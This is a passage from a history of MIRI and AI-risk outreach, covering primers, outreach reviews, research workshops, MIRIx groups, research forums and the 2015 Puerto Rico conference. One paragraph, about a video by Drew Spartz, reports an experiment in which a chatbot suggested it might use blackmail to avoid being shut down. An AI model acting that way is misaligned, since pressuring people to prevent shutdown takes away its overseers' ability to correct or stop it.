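Programme income, which came mostly from the Summit, disappeared after the sale, and spending fell by almost half. The figures do not show which assets were sold in 2012 and 2013, but the timing suggests that the roughly $700,000 from those sales was largely payment for the Summit and the brand. Donations rose by about a third in 2013, so giving up the conference does not seem to have driven donors away, at least at first.

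*Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that some supporters welcomed the focus on research after the sale, while others feared that the new owner would dilute the Summit's concern with the long-term future. The second group had some reason to worry, since Singularity University planned to expand the programme to cover energy, medicine, entrepreneurship and design.

The reasons MIRI gave in December and in April also conflict somewhat. In December it said that qualified researchers were available and that it lacked only the money to hire them. By April it was undecided about hiring any mathematicians, and first wanted to learn from small, cheap workshops how to produce good research. It also said that very few people could do valuable work on AI strategy. Movement-building had clearly attracted supporters, but MIRI did not yet know whether it had produced a research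 team.

### MIRI's return to public communication

MIRI now says that from about 2006 to 2012 it was mainly trying to establish communities and fields of inquiry, including the rationality community. It then concentrated on research for about a decade. At the start of 2024 it announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It also launched a technical AI governance team that year.

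MIRI had become very pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time. After the release of ChatGPT, it had also found that the public and policymakers took the danger more seriously than it expected. It wanted to help bring about an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, so it now needed to reach governments and the people who influence them. At least one staff member disagreed with the change, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength and that it should do more technical work to support regulation.

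By 2024, MIRI could afford a much larger effort than in its early years. It spent $6.5 million that year, about ten times as much as in 2010, according to ProPublica. But its income was only $1.5 million, so it paid for most of the work out of savings.

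## Introductory texts and what they achieved

The argument about AI risk has many steps, and strangers who hear only the conclusion tend to think the speaker is a crank. The community and its allies therefore wrote primers. These ranged from short e-books to the Sequences, which takes about 60 hours to read.

### Inferential distance

Yudkowsky described the difficulty in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, published in October 2007. He supposed that our ancestors lived in bands of at most 200 people who all knew much the same things. Someone who had found an oasis only had to say where it was, because everybody knew what an oasis was. Anyone who made a claim with no obvious support was probably a liar or an idiot. Yudkowsky thought that people still expect explanations to be this short, so they go back one step in an argument when they need to go back several.

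For example, a biologist can defend evolution to a physicist by calling it the simplest explanation, because physicists have learned to give simplicity a lot of weight. Someone without that training hears a mildly interesting point and wonders why the biologist is so sure of it. The biologist then decides that talking to non-scientists is pointless.

Yudkowsky advises authors to start from what their readers already accept and to support each claim before relying on it. This advice does not depend on the story about prehistoric bands, which is speculative.

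This makes a text longer, which gives readers more chances to get bored and stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an argument has five hard steps and 80% of readers follow each one. Only 33% get to the end. If the author splits every step into two easier ones that 95% of readers follow, 60% get to the end. But if a tenth of readers also give up at each step out of boredom, 19% finish the short version and 21% finish the long one, so the extra explanation gains very little. A long primer needs something besides the argument to keep people reading.

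An author who fails to convince people can always blame inferential distance rather than the argument. Hanson and Goertzel knew the background as well as almost anyone and still rejected important parts of the case, so missing background cannot explain all of the disagreement.

### The range of primers

The Sequences were meant to interest people who wanted to reason better, whether or not they cared about AI. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky wrote that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals in detail. He said this statement relied on more of his earlier posts than any other. So his essays on bias, evolution and probability were partly background for a claim about AI, but a reader could enjoy them without reaching that claim.

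The length of the Sequences was still a problem. According to Karnofsky's notes, by early 2011 Yudkowsky was trying to turn them into two marketable books. That autumn, members were also going through the old posts in order, with a short summary and a new discussion for each. *[SEQ RERUN] Expecting Short Inferential Distances* summarizes the original essay in three sentences.

Muehlhauser wrote most of the shorter primers. His *Singularity FAQ* (2011) used questions and answers, which suits readers who already have an objection in mind. *So You Want to Save the World* was for people ready to act. It told most of them to donate to an organisation such as the Singularity Institute, and pointed capable researchers to its list of open problems.

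That list lacked a detailed technical research agenda. In *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"*, Muehlhauser wrote that people who become convinced often begin by asking for one. *So You Want to Save the World* gave only broad categories of questions. The institute had not explained much of its agenda anywhere, and Muehlhauser thought much of it should stay secret. A good mathematician could therefore read a primer, be convinced, and still have little to work on. A note at the top of LessWrong's copy of *So You Want to Save the World* now calls it "very out-of-date".

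Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon also wrote *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), a chapter for an academic book. On *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*, a commenter who had not read articles on AI before listed where they got lost. They did not know what a classical Von Neumann computing architecture was, which a short definition would fix. They also could not see how the first section led to the conclusion that there was a significant probability of AI this century. The second complaint is more serious because an expert might have made it too.

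Stuart Armstrong, of the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the short book *Smarter Than Us* in late 2012. MIRI took more than a year to publish it because its staff did not have time to turn the manuscript into an e-book.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) was a scholarly book, and MIRI planned to count any help with promoting it as outreach to researchers rather than to the public. Brundage (2015), reviewing it in *Futures*, divides it roughly into three parts: how people might build a superintelligence, why it would be dangerous, and what to do about it. Even LessWrong's members found help with the book useful. Their *Superintelligence Reading Group* covered a few sections at a time and summarised the claims with page numbers. It began with Bostrom's point that economic growth has sped up enormously over human history, which makes another large jump more plausible.

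### A worked example: *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*

Muehlhauser began publishing *Facing the Singularity* on its own website in 2011, one chapter at a time. MIRI released it as an e-book in 2013 under the title *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*. The book opens by claiming that machines will surpass human intelligence this century. The institute's 2010 paper was much less confident and gave no date. The claims in the book's 15 chapters build on one another roughly as follows.

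| Chapters | What the reader has to accept |
|---|---|
| 1 | The author takes evidence seriously and knows he might be biased |
| 2 to 4 | Good reasoning follows definite laws |
| 5 and 6 | Human judgment breaks those laws, especially on the subject of AI |
| 7 to 9 | Machines can be intelligent, and can become far more intelligent than people |
| 10 and 11 | A conclusion can be horrible and still be true, and nothing guarantees that humanity will survive |
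| 12 and 13 | Nobody knows how to give an AI good goals, and an AI could improve itself very quickly |
| 14 and 15 | Safety research has to come first, and success would be wonderful |

Muehlhauser's *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* doesn't define intelligence until after its first six chapters. He expected readers to make predictable mistakes as soon as they started thinking about AI, so he tried to address those first. LessWrong members commented on the chapters on the book's discussion page, and Muehlhauser revised some chapters in response.

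In *My Own Story*, Muehlhauser describes how he lost his evangelical Christian faith, started an atheist blog and, around 2010, came across Good's paragraph about the intelligence explosion. He spent a week looking for counterarguments and then accepted that an intelligence explosion was likely. He also raises the suspicion that he had lost one epic mission and needed another. One of his answers is that readers of his blog who respected his honesty had followed him to LessWrong. This is weak evidence, because readers who trust a writer's honesty may follow him even when he is wrong.

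One commenter worried that the chapter would sound like "I used to have traditional religion. Now I have Singularitarianism!" Another, who was wary of the whole subject, felt somewhat reassured because Muehlhauser had openly discussed the resemblance to religion.

*The Crazy Robot's Rebellion* describes well-known experiments on bias. In one, people would pay little more to save 200,000 birds than to save 2,000. Muehlhauser presents this in a few sentences as a clear example of human craziness, but one reader could not see what was crazy about it. The reader said that if they had $100 for charity and birds were the best use of it, they would give $100 however many birds there were.

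Other members explained the point in a long exchange, and one of them eventually conceded that a hard limit on what people can spend would explain the result. A step that Muehlhauser had thought easy turned out to need several more steps. Another commenter suggested expanding the descriptions of the biases for people new to them.

The chapter also says that people who really want to know the truth will spend thousands of hours studying good reasoning. One reader took 38 minutes to read 1% of the Sequences and worked out that the whole series would take just over 60 hours. He asked whether Muehlhauser had meant hundreds of hours rather than thousands.

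In *Not Built to Think About AI*, Muehlhauser applies these findings to AI. People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and their only examples of superhuman AI come from films. He infers that they will underestimate the danger, because they have never seen humanity wiped out and the heroes in films always win. But films are also full of machines that attack people, so the same bias could make readers overestimate the danger. His warning is therefore a good reason to distrust intuitions about AI in general, not just the reassuring ones.

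*Superstition in Retreat* is about the belief that general intelligence is unique to humans. Muehlhauser points to tasks machines had already taken over. In 2009, for example, a robot called Adam formed and tested its own hypotheses about yeast. He says AI "must come, if scientific progress continues". A reader asked whether this meant that AI was inevitable, that science could not go on without it, or that people had a duty to build it.

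*Plenty of Room Above Us* lists advantages a machine could have over a brain. For example, nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second or slower, and a machine can send signals about four million times faster. In his talk *Superintelligence*, published on Idle Words, Maciej Cegłowski, a critic of the AI risk argument, granted that there is no reason in advance to think humans are near the limit of intelligence. He added that the limit might be two times or sixty thousand times human intelligence, and that nobody knows how to find out.

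Some of the listed advantages have held up better than others. Muehlhauser expected that engineers could build machines around near-optimal methods of reasoning, and that such machines could easily inspect and edit their own thinking. Today's leading systems are large neural networks, which even their makers struggle to understand.

*Don't Flinch Away* opens with Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese soldier who kept fighting in the Philippine jungle until 1974 because he could not bear to believe that Japan had lost. Muehlhauser recommends that readers facing unwelcome conclusions prepare a "line of retreat". Before weighing the evidence, they should imagine that the frightening claim is true and work out how they would live with it, so that their conclusion is not determined by fear.

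One reader tried leaving himself a line of retreat and found that it did not help. If he came to believe that the Singularity was near, he would feel obliged to put everything he had into it and abandon social causes he thought were important, which would mean "a life that I enjoy much less". This is a difficulty for a primer whose later chapters call for action, because readers have more reason to find a flaw when agreeing would require more of them.

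Muehlhauser also used creationists as an example of people who avoid evidence. A creationist with a biochemistry degree objected that this would put off a large part of the American public. Another commenter answered that creationists were largely irrelevant to the discussion until they changed their minds. The next chapter, *No God to Save Us* (2012), would have lost many religious readers anyway, although someone could accept its main point, that the laws of physics permit human extinction, without being an atheist.

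*Value is Complex and Fragile* has the book's most memorable example. A man in a wheelchair has a device that makes any outcome he names more likely, and his mother is trapped in a burning building. When he asks it to get her out, the gas main explodes and throws her body clear. After many more attempts, he describes the result he wants in detail. A fireman brings her out safely, but the other twelve people in the building die or suffer terrible injuries. Muehlhauser concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes all human values.

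He compares this to a friend's virtual assistant who, when asked for a bicycle to buy that day, sent a list of bicycles from all over the world. He argues that a machine that did not evolve alongside humans would have even less common sense. This argument is now dated, since a current chatbot would understand the request. The more important worry still applies, because a machine can understand what people want without having the goal of doing it.

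*Intelligence Explosion* then covers self-improvement. Muehlhauser was unhappy with his first version and took it down to rewrite it.

In *The AI Problem, with Solutions*, Muehlhauser asks readers to donate to MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute, and to persuade others, especially AI researchers, philanthropists, clever young people and influential people. He wants work on making AI safe to outpace work on making it powerful. One reader called this hopeless, arguing that people had largely failed to deal with the harm done by energy production despite having decades to do it, and that AI would give them far less time.

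In the final chapter, *Engineering Utopia*, Muehlhauser promises a world without pain, ageing or poverty if things go well. One reader suggested he promise an end only to involuntary suffering, because many people value sad music and would not want to lose it. Another asked him to warn that the real outcome would probably be completely different, and he did.

Two commenters asked who the book was for. Muehlhauser said he would try to answer later and wished he had more time to test it on readers. The discussion thread was a poor substitute for such testing because most commenters were LessWrong members, already familiar with much of the book's thinking. They were good at finding broken links and doubtful claims, but they couldn't show where an ordinary reader would give up.

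### The 2013 outreach review

MIRI looked back at its outreach after the 2013 change of strategy, in what Muehlhauser called a personal and qualitative review. He divided the work into direct outreach, which told people about the problem of controlling a superintelligence, and indirect outreach, which introduced them to related ideas, such as effective altruism or applied rationality, that might make the problem easier to understand later. MIRI recorded these results for its direct outreach.

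| Direct outreach | Result |
|---|---|
| MIRI's new website | 28,613 visitors a month, about twice as many as the old one |
| Website of *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* | 2,336 visitors a month |
| Two other small websites | 129 and 50 visitors a month |
| *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* e-book | 1,379 copies sold from April to November |
| *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* e-book | At least 1,240 downloads since September |
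| Newsletter | Rose from 9,152 to 10,024 subscribers |
| Two events in the Bay Area | About 65 and 75 guests, mostly close friends of MIRI |
| Two reviews of James Barrat's book on AI risk, *Our Final Invention* | At least 80 sales of Barrat's book |

These numbers are small for a cause that was supposed to concern all of humanity. MIRI's page for the e-book suggests a price of $2.99 but lets buyers pay nothing. If the same terms applied in 2013, some of the 1,379 copies sold may have been free. MIRI also invited several major journalists to each event but got no major stories.

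The indirect efforts looked better. MIRI kept Yudkowsky on salary while he wrote new chapters of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and gave more than 2,500 paperbacks of the first 17 chapters to schools, universities and companies. The paperback stops partway through chapter 17, so anyone who wanted to continue had to go to that chapter online. Chapter 17 got noticeably more visits than the chapters around it, and Muehlhauser guessed that 100 to 400 people a month were arriving from the paperback. Unless people were passing copies around, the higher figure could not have lasted long, because 400 new readers a month would outnumber the copies in under seven months.

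Carl Shulman, a MIRI researcher, also worked on research and careers advice for the Centre for Effective Altruism. The review credits this work with measurable effects on the money and attention going to long-term causes, but gives no figures.

When Muehlhauser saw someone do something useful for MIRI for the first time, such as donating or doing research, he usually asked how they had got involved and traced the story back to its beginning. The most common first contact was the Harry Potter novel, followed by the Sequences. This fits the reader surveys, in which around a fifth of respondents had found LessWrong through the novel.

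Yudkowsky's story about a boy wizard brought in more help than books about AI. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he told the science journalist John Horgan that he could explain a proof of Bayes' theorem with diagrams, but to make someone feel what it is like to use the theorem, he had to write a story about a character who does. The story also kept people reading, which the more direct primers had trouble doing.

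Muehlhauser concluded that indirect outreach was more worthwhile, because the people it attracted were more likely to do something useful once they heard about AI. MIRI's staff had tried several ways of explaining superintelligence directly to strangers at networking events, with negligible results. For 2014, he planned to produce more Harry Potter chapters and paperbacks and an e-book of the Sequences, and to do even less direct outreach than before, with *Smarter Than Us* as one of the exceptions.

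### Why the conversations are weak evidence

Muehlhauser questioned only people who had helped, so his method could not show how many others had read the same things and done nothing. In an invented example, 500,000 people read the novel and 50 later help, while 1,400 read the e-book and 5 later help. The novel would be the first contact for ten times as many helpers, but each reader of the e-book would be about 36 times as likely to help. To decide which to fund, MIRI would also need to know how much it costs to find one more reader for each.

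Asking about first contact also favours whatever people tend to read first. Someone might enjoy the novel at 17, read some of the Sequences at 19, and then take AI risk seriously because of *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*. Muehlhauser's method gives all the credit to the novel, but without the later reading this person might only have become a fan of it. Indirect outreach depends on people having something more direct to read afterwards, so it is hard to compare the two as alternatives.

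The people who answered may also have been unrepresentative. Muehlhauser ran MIRI, so he was most likely to notice people who came through its circles, and MIRI's co-founder wrote the novel. MIRI was collecting more data, which Muehlhauser thought would probably adjust his conclusions slightly but might overturn them.

A randomised trial would have been more convincing. MIRI was already sending paperbacks to schools, so it could have sent copies to a random half of a list and compared the two groups later. But very few readers went on to help MIRI. If one in a thousand did, 2,500 copies would produce two or three helpers, too few to tell apart from chance. The trial would have had to measure something more common, such as whether students could explain the argument or found it plausible a few months later.

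### From primers to paid videos

Later introductions include online courses, in which small groups discuss a set of readings, and AISafety.info, a website that answers newcomers' questions. The idea of inferential distance is also still in use. A May 2025 LessWrong post, which describes what its authors learned from briefing more than 70 lawmakers about AI, links to Yudkowsky's 2007 essay.

Yudkowsky returned to direct outreach in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public written with Nate Soares of MIRI. Its title is the conclusion that earlier primers reached only after many chapters of preparation. Readers needed much less preparation by then, because most had used a chatbot and no longer needed persuading that machines could do intellectual work.

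By 2025 some groups were paying people who already had large audiences. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for about a dozen experienced video creators, which ended with an event in Berkeley in 2026. At least one of the creators had made videos about romance novels. During the fellowship, 60% of their output had to be about AI's effects on society, which could include job losses as well as extinction. The Future of Life Institute had also funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

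ControlAI, a British non-profit, reached far more people by paying for collaborations and sponsorships than through its own YouTube channel. The channel's videos from 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow got 1.8 million. These audiences also differ from LessWrong's, where men once made up about nine in ten survey respondents. One fellow, Janet Oganah, said that around 70% of her viewers were women.

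Some of the new communicators have stopped leading people through the argument step by step. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade Research, practised on strangers in bars, airports and taxis. Technical terms meant nothing to them, but they wanted to hear more when he said, "I think we might all die". Yudkowsky had warned in 2007 that people who make a claim without obvious support will seem crazy. Ladish's experience suggests that a startling claim can at least get a stranger to ask what supports it, though strangers who choose to keep talking are not a random sample.

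Attention is also much easier to measure than belief. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI risk, published one about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he found a detail in the research paper that let him replace "blackmail" with "murder" in the title. It went on to get 10 million views, which is good evidence about titles but not much evidence of what viewers believed afterwards.

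The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI. Researchers could test whether a video changes people's minds by randomly assigning them to watch it or something unrelated, then asking both groups the same question. View counts don't measure whether viewers were persuaded, and even the presenters may not be convinced. Hank Green, who presented the sponsored SciShow episode, said he took the various views seriously but leaned towards thinking it was "silly to think AI would kill us".

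## From discussion groups to research groups, 2012 to 2015

In November 2012 four people met in Berkeley for a week to work on the mathematics of self-improving AI. They were Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, according to MIRI (2013). The meeting was an experiment, and its success gave MIRI a way to turn some supporters into researchers just as it was deciding to favour research over outreach.

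The group's problem came from the old argument about stable goals. A machine that redesigns itself needs to check that its successor will keep the same goals, and the most reliable check would be a mathematical proof. But Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove that everything it proves is true. A machine that relied on proof could therefore fully verify only successors that reasoned in a weaker system than its own, and would lose some reasoning power with every redesign. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle.

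The four started with a related difficulty, Tarski's theorem that a language of this kind cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express sentences like "this sentence is false". Instead of truth, the four let the language refer to the probabilities the system assigns to sentences. Consider a sentence stating that its own probability is below one half. If the system assigned it less than one half and had access to that value, the sentence would certainly be true, so its probability should have been 1. If the system assigned it more than one half, the sentence would certainly be false, so its probability should have been 0. The only stable value is one half. This works as long as the system has access to its own probabilities only to within some margin of error, which can be arbitrarily small but not zero.

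The proof showed that such probabilities exist but gave no way to compute them, so nobody could have programmed the result into a machine. The mathematics was still publishable, and it had taken one week of work.

### The workshops of 2013

MIRI held five workshops the next year. The first, in April, had 12 participants and lasted three weeks, though only five stayed throughout. The participants tried as many problems as they could, so that MIRI could learn which were tractable and who was good at them. The other four each lasted a week, with 8 to 13 people and narrower topics. Each workshop opened with a day or two of tutorials, and then participants worked at whiteboards. At one workshop, the group ordered dinner in after a researcher asked what they would talk about in a restaurant with no whiteboards.

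The April workshop led to a paper on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In this version the players are programs that can read each other's code. Suppose each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will, and betrays it otherwise. Löb's theorem, which had been an obstacle in the work on self-improvement, implies that both will cooperate. The theorem says that if a system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can prove X. Here X is "both programs cooperate". A proof of X would make both programs cooperate, so the theorem applies, and both programs can find the proof.

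The July workshop was less productive, and its main result was negative. Participants showed that a method that becomes certain of every true statement of the form "all numbers have this property" can give zero probability to slightly more complicated statements that are also true. Results were also slow to appear, even as drafts. *Results from MIRI's December workshop* explains that the December participants therefore set aside time to write while the ideas were fresh, and produced seven short reports.

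MIRI invited people it knew and, from June 2013, also took applications through its website. By the end of the year it had received 227 serious applications, of which it had judged 60 promising and had yet to process 47. Of the promising applicants, 23 came to a workshop that year. About half of those 23, or roughly a third of the year's 35 participants, had had little or no contact with MIRI before.

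The website also listed recommended courses. Nate Soares, who worked at Google, studied several of the textbooks on the list to prepare for his first workshop in December 2013. According to later notes on his post *The mechanics of my recent productivity*, he became a full-time researcher at MIRI in April 2014 and its executive director in June 2015. Few participants probably went that far, but his case shows how quickly a reader could become a researcher when there was so little competition.

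Muehlhauser judged that MIRI had published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in the previous twelve years, though it had spent most of those years on other things. He expected to hire two of the workshop participants, but the workshops had led to less independent work than he had hoped. Only 15 of the 35 participants had a doctorate, and only three held a university post at assistant professor level or above. The most common complaint he heard from the senior researchers MIRI wanted was that its work was too informal or too unclear to be worth the effort of understanding.

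MIRI planned to draw in mathematicians who did not care about AI risk, but he had also learned that the people who contributed most were those explicitly thinking about Friendly AI. The others could work all day on something that looked very close to what MIRI needed but was no use to it. He still thought such people could help, and he had found earlier academic work related to every problem Yudkowsky had described. But MIRI still needed people who accepted the argument, and the local groups had many of them.

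### MIRIx

MIRIx, the programme that paid for local research groups, began as an idea from the Los Angeles LessWrong meetup. Some members wanted to hold their own "mini" version of a MIRI workshop. MIRI worried that people would think it was running the event, so it suggested the name "MIRIx", after the independent TEDx talks. MIRI also paid for the food.

Nine people came to the first meeting in April 2014 and worked for seven hours, according to *Summary of the first SoCal FAI Workshop*. One topic was how to repair a set of probabilities that contradict each other. They thought of the consistent sets as a flat surface in a larger space, so the repair would be to move to the nearest point on it. If exactly one of three statements is true, their probabilities should add up to 1, but someone might give them probabilities of 1, 1 and 0. The nearest point whose coordinates add up to 1 is ⅔,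 ⅔ and −⅓, but a probability cannot be negative. The organiser discovered this problem only after spending most of the next day writing up the idea.

He still called the meeting a success, because it had introduced several mathematical people to the problems and made them want to continue. One participant who knew little mathematics found it slightly frightening that the others took no breaks, but planned to return.

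A month later MIRI (2014) offered to fund similar groups anywhere. A workshop could be as simple as some friends reading MIRI's papers over snacks, then going out to dinner. MIRI reimbursed expenses and sometimes sent a researcher to the first meeting. It hoped to find people to invite to its own workshops and eventually hire.

The Los Angeles group is the best example of this. Scott Garrabrant, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, recounts its origin in *History of the Development of Logical Induction*. He had not applied to a MIRI workshop. In December 2013 he described an idea about probability and logic to Abram Demski, whom he knew only as a smart person from his local meetup. Demski turned out to be almost the only other person working on the same problem, and they started the group together.

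Their problem was logical uncertainty, which means being unsure of something that pure calculation would settle. In the summer of 2014 Garrabrant gave the group a test case, a sequence of powers of 3 that grows so fast that nobody will ever work out the first digit of its third member. The question was what probability a computer should give to that digit being a 1. By Benford's law, the first digit of many naturally occurring numbers is *d* with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), which is about 30.1% for a 1. A programmer could type in that answer, but the group wanted a general method that would find the right probability for any sequence of statements whose truth looks like the flips of a biased coin.

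They failed for about six months. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, gave a method that works. They first defined "looks like a coin". Let a program of *k* bits pick out some of the statements, and let *r* be the share of the first *m* it picks that are true. If the coin's bias is *p*, then for some constant *c* every such program must satisfy

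|*r* − *p*| < *c k* √(log log *m*) / √*m*

so no short program can find a group of statements that is true noticeably more or less often than the rest. Their algorithm tries many candidate probabilities for a new statement. It keeps the one that best fits the record of similar statements already settled, where short programs decide what counts as similar. Garrabrant himself called his first version "really hacky and ugly".

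He asked MIRI for a summer job to write it up, became a contractor instead, and joined full time in December 2015. Two months later, while walking to work, he saw how to combine the test with another requirement: the probabilities should work like market prices that no gambler with limited money can exploit for unlimited winnings. The idea became *Logical Induction* (2016), one of MIRI's best-known papers.

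The University of Waterloo's group started more quietly in February 2015, when four people from the local LessWrong list met to read three papers and mainly concluded that they needed to learn more logic (Eisenstat 2015, *MIRIxUW workshop report*). Three months later, Sam Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Garrabrant's co-author Evan Lloyd were three of the five outside participants at the first of MIRI's six introductory workshops. By late 2017 MIRI's *Research Workshops* listed Eisenstat as a staff member.

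Most groups left behind much less than these successes. MIRI's page for the programme names 15 groups, from Seattle to Kagoshima in Japan. It leaves out Waterloo's group and one that a student was starting in Irvine when MIRI published a guide for the groups. *A new field guide for MIRIx*, which announced the guide, describes Seattle's group as restarting, so the listed groups did not necessarily meet regularly. MIRI ended the programme in 2024. But the programme mostly paid for things like food, so two researchers may well have justified the cost of all the groups.

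The groups also had to decide what was safe to discuss. The announcement of the *Second MIRIxLosAngeles meeting* ruled out discussing practical ways of making an AI's reasoning fast enough for the real world, since these might speed up dangerous AI. There were no written guidelines, and Demski summarised the official policy as thinking hard about whether publishing something would raise or lower the risk. One forum member objected that people with a clever idea are strongly tempted to convince themselves it is safe.

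### A restricted forum

Much of the earlier research discussion had taken place on a closed email list that grew out of a decision theory workshop in 2010. LessWrong was the obvious public alternative, but *New forum for MIRI research* says that academics MIRI sent there wondered why people were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter next to the decision theory.

MIRI therefore built a separate site, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. Anyone could read it, but at first only invited members could post. From March 2015, outsiders could submit links to their own work, and each link became public once two members had liked it. People who submitted good work could become members.

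The forum's main advantage was that its members already knew the background that the primers had tried to teach newcomers. Benja Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher, explained in the forum's first post, *Welcome!*, that several finished results were still unpublished because it was hard to explain to a stranger why they mattered. On the forum she could leave out most of that explanation. The forum also gave members a place to post small results. Garrabrant wrote that posting there became a major part of his motivation while he was working on the Benford paper.

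The forum's narrow rules also made recent advances in machine learning off-topic unless they bore directly on MIRI's problems, which infuriated one LessWrong member. He thought theory and practice usually advance together, and researchers could learn a lot from modest problems such as stopping a recommendation system from showing whisky advertisements to alcoholics. A MIRI researcher who belonged to the forum replied that it made sense to solve the problem first for a computer with unlimited computing power and then scale the solution down. The critic expected AGI in 10 to 15 years and asked whether MIRI would have anything practical by then. The researcher thought AGI that soon was fairly unlikely.

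The critic's timeline looks much more plausible in 2026 than it did then, and the leading systems grew out of the machine learning that the forum had treated as peripheral. He was wrong to think the forum would not welcome a post about whether deep learning could learn human values, since the researcher said it would be on-topic. But people who work on machine learning were unlikely to read that far into the rules. MIRI held its first workshop on machine learning and safety in August 2016.

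In October 2018, the LessWrong team replaced the site with the Alignment Forum, which covered a wider range of approaches. Habryka (2018) wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that a core goal was to make it easier for new people to start doing research. According to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*, the founders had considered a journal or a conference, which an earlier generation would have built, but chose a forum because they expected its peer review to be faster and more thorough.

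Only about 50 to 100 people could post directly, mostly researchers at places such as DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI. According to *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, everyone else started on LessWrong, where they could get feedback and improve. This let people like Garrabrant, whose first contribution had been a LessWrong post, contribute without requiring busy researchers to read every newcomer's post.

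### Cambridge and Boston

Neither the workshops nor the forum brought in many senior academics. In its review of 2013, MIRI wrote that experienced professors "are not yet knocking down our door" to ask what they could work on, though many graduate students were.

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. Price and Rees were already eminent, which made the centre hard to dismiss as a group of internet enthusiasts, and Tallinn could help pay for it. The centre planned to study AI as one of several risks.

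The Future of Life Institute, which opened in Boston in 2014, brought together academics and members of the rationality community. Tallinn was a founder here too, along with the physicists Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Anthony Aguirre, the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark, and Viktoriya Krakovna, a Harvard doctoral student active in the local rationality community. Volunteers ran it at first. Its professors could write to other professors, and it had capable people willing to organise events unpaid. It remained independent of any university and soon became better known for bringing researchers together and funding them than for doing its own research.

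### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The institute's first big project was a conference in Puerto Rico at the start of January 2015. The institute invited leading AI researchers from universities and companies, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Economists, lawyers and people who had worried about AI risk for years also came. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists MIRI as a co-organiser. The organisers kept journalists out and applied the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it. Researchers could therefore take the risk seriously there without ending up in sensational news stories.

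Soon afterwards the institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", with a longer document of suggested topics. These included the legal liability of self-driving cars and ways to verify that software works, as well as the control of much more capable systems. Thousands of people signed the letter, including many prominent AI researchers. They could sign without agreeing that AI might cause human extinction, so a signature is weak evidence that someone accepted the argument about superintelligence. But the letter did make the subject easier to raise with colleagues.

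Elon Musk, who had attended, then gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research. The institute's *Request for proposals* set a deadline of 17 May for full proposals, and scheduled recommendations for around 1 July and the first payments for September. In July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, using Musk's money and some from Open Philanthropy.

The grants made it much easier to join the field. A professor who won one could keep the same job, hire a student and publish in the usual places. The letter showed researchers that others were already taking part.

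It is hard to say how much each factor mattered. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out a few months earlier, and rapid progress in machine learning was making the subject seem less remote. The same conference in 2005 would probably have attracted far fewer people. But MIRI could point to the same book and the same progress, and its introductory workshops that summer still drew mostly students, programmers and junior academics. The institute added hosts whom senior researchers already respected, a statement they could sign without embarrassment, and money.

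MIRI also benefited. In the summer of 2016 it listed a colloquium series on "robust and beneficial AI", a phrase from the letter. The first workshop in the series included participants from Google Research, IBM Research and the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, a leading centre for deep learning.

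## GiveWell, effective altruism and the case for donors

Open Philanthropy, a funder led by Holden Karnofsky, provided part of the money for the 2015 grants. Three years earlier, Karnofsky had told donors that withholding money from the Singularity Institute would probably do more for its mission than giving. He wrote at length about his reasons both times, which left an unusually good record of how he changed his mind.

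### A sceptic's first contacts

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell in 2007 to find charities with good evidence that they work. Around then, Karnofsky began meeting people from the community, including Vassar and Shulman, who told him about AI risk. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he recalls that he found the subject fascinating and saw no reason to assume that a powerful AI would share human values. But he felt unqualified to judge the institute's arguments. Hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed them, which he took as a sign that the experts had strong counterarguments they hadn't bothered to publish.

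Many of the institute's supporters told Karnofsky that the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. He called this "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward. On GiveWell's blog in 2010, he explained that he objected to acting on a story with so little evidence behind it that he could not put any number on it. He did not object to small probabilities, and would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figures.

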